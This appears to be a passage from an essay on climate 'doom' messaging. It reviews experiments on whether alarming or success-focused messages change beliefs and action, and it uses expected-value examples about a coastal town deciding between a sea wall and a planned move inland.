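Readers can detect a shift like this by replacing "doom" or "catastrophe" with a full description of the outcome every time it appears, then checking whether the probability still applies to that outcome. The speaker may be able to justify moving from one outcome to the other. In the numerical example, someone could say that one global catastrophe in 30 would end in extinction, and listeners could then ask for the evidence.

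### Do messages of doom make people act?

People might defend exaggeration if it got others to act. The largest experiment on this question had mixed results. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* describes how researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or to a literary passage as a control. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of warming.

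The doom message raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other message. But it seemed to reduce the work people did on a tedious number-checking task, in which each completed page paid for planting a tree. In Scientific American, members of the research team add that doom messages had no overall effect on climate beliefs or support for climate policies. Among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change, the message lowered support for policies.

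The result for trees should be treated with some caution because the doom message was among those that took longest to complete, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for this, some of the 11 interventions still reduced tree planting, while five others now increased it.

In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) asked 521 British adults to rate how manipulative ordinary and extreme climate headlines seemed on a seven-point scale. Those given no warning rated the ordinary headlines 3.31 and the extreme ones 4.40. Those who first watched a short video about emotional manipulation in headlines rated the extreme ones 5.34. The video improved people's ability to tell the two kinds apart by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

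People who found the extreme headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the environment, with intentions 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale for each extra point of perceived manipulation. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that doom messages may undermine the will to act, but this is only a correlation, and another of their results counts against it. The video raised perceived manipulation by almost a full point. If that perception reduced intentions, viewers' intentions should have been about 0.12 points lower than the control group's, but they were slightly higher, at 3.32 against 3.28. Perhaps people who already don't want to act are quicker to call the headlines manipulative.

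Messages about success have been more effective. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one described climate campaigns that had worked and the happiness people can get from taking part. It increased public advocacy, such as joining a group or agreeing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (0.30 standard deviations), and political advocacy by 6 points (0.16). A message that combined frightening consequences with possible solutions was less effective, but it was also about injustice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fear.

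Different unpleasant emotions may have different effects. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* found that more fear and less dread were associated with greater support for climate policy, but neither emotion predicted effort on the tree-planting task. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), vivid messages written as if from the future stirred American parents' emotions but did not get them to do more.

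These experiments mostly tested alarming messages rather than the belief that it is too late. *I have no future*, a commentary on that belief, argues that it causes despair and undermines action. The American survey of young people gives some reason to doubt that it undermines action, since many who thought humanity was doomed were still likely to vote for climate action. Bilén's *Climate Doom and Policy Support* registers a US experiment on people's beliefs about society's long-term path, due to finish in January 2027.

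### Does grading the danger make people too calm?

Marvel objects to treating climate change as pass or fail. She compares talk of the apocalypse to superhero films, whose makers seem to assume that nobody will care about anything less than total destruction. She thinks people can care about a loss without believing it will end all life. A pass-or-fail view also hides important differences. If the test is whether today's coastline survives, the world fails with or without strict cuts in emissions, but those cuts would matter a great deal to people living on land that stayed dry as a result.

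There is also evidence that gradual change leaves people too calm. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about an imaginary town with a skating lake. Some saw a graph of average winter temperatures, and others saw whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong, but the lake group rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10 and the temperature group rated it at 6.6, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

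In a second experiment, 73 percent of those who saw the lake data thought there had been a sudden change, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures, although the underlying change was gradual in both. Liu and colleagues think this illusion partly explains the stronger reaction. But they measured how serious people thought the effects were, and the tree-planting experiment shows that a message can impress people without increasing their effort.

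People can accept these results and still grade the danger. The climate changes by degrees, but a particular lake either froze last winter or didn't. Officials could similarly tell residents which streets will be under water after half a meter of sea-level rise and which after a full meter. That would be alarming enough for the people who live there, without anyone claiming that humanity's survival was at stake.

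### When one loss is certain

Suppose Mara learns that nothing can save today's coasts. By her original weights, her total loss rises from 0.78 to 0.82. Now someone proposes a program that would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raise the chance of thriving inland by the same amount. Survival and the long future each have a weight of 0.1, so the program is worth

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.002

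to her. It was worth exactly the same before she heard the news. Her verdict has become gloomier, but she has as much reason as ever to support the program, and it no longer has to compete with hopeless plans to save the coasts.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* also argues that expecting to lose almost everything is no reason to throw away the rest. If a fire destroyed $999,000 of your million dollars, you wouldn't burn the remaining $1,000. The author does think that likely doom should shift the balance a little from preparing for the future toward enjoying what is valuable now, such as time with family.

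Protecting one good can be worth less when it depends on another good that may be lost. A sea wall whose benefits begin in 2200 is worth half as much if there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will be alive to use it. Losing the coasts would not make preventing extinction less valuable in this way, unless Mara thinks that life inland would not be worth living.

When a loss is likely, that can also be a reason to adapt to it instead of trying to prevent it. Suppose the people of Mara's town value their present way of life at 100 and can afford either a wall or a planned move inland. The wall would save everything or nothing. The move would certainly preserve 30 of the 100, because neighbors could stay together and keep some of their customs. If the wall has a 50 percent chance of working, its expected value is 50 and they should build it. If new measurements of the ice lower that chance to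 20 percent, its expected value falls to 20 and they should move.

The residents would be giving up on the wall while it still had a one-in-five chance of success, so they don't need to wait until the town is certainly doomed. But if they called the town doomed when the wall still had a 40 percent chance, they would give up an expected value of 40 for a certain 30. Some residents might reasonably prefer the safer choice even then. If they decide to leave and start well before the water arrives, they can move the graves, record what the older fishers know and find land where neighbors can live near one another.
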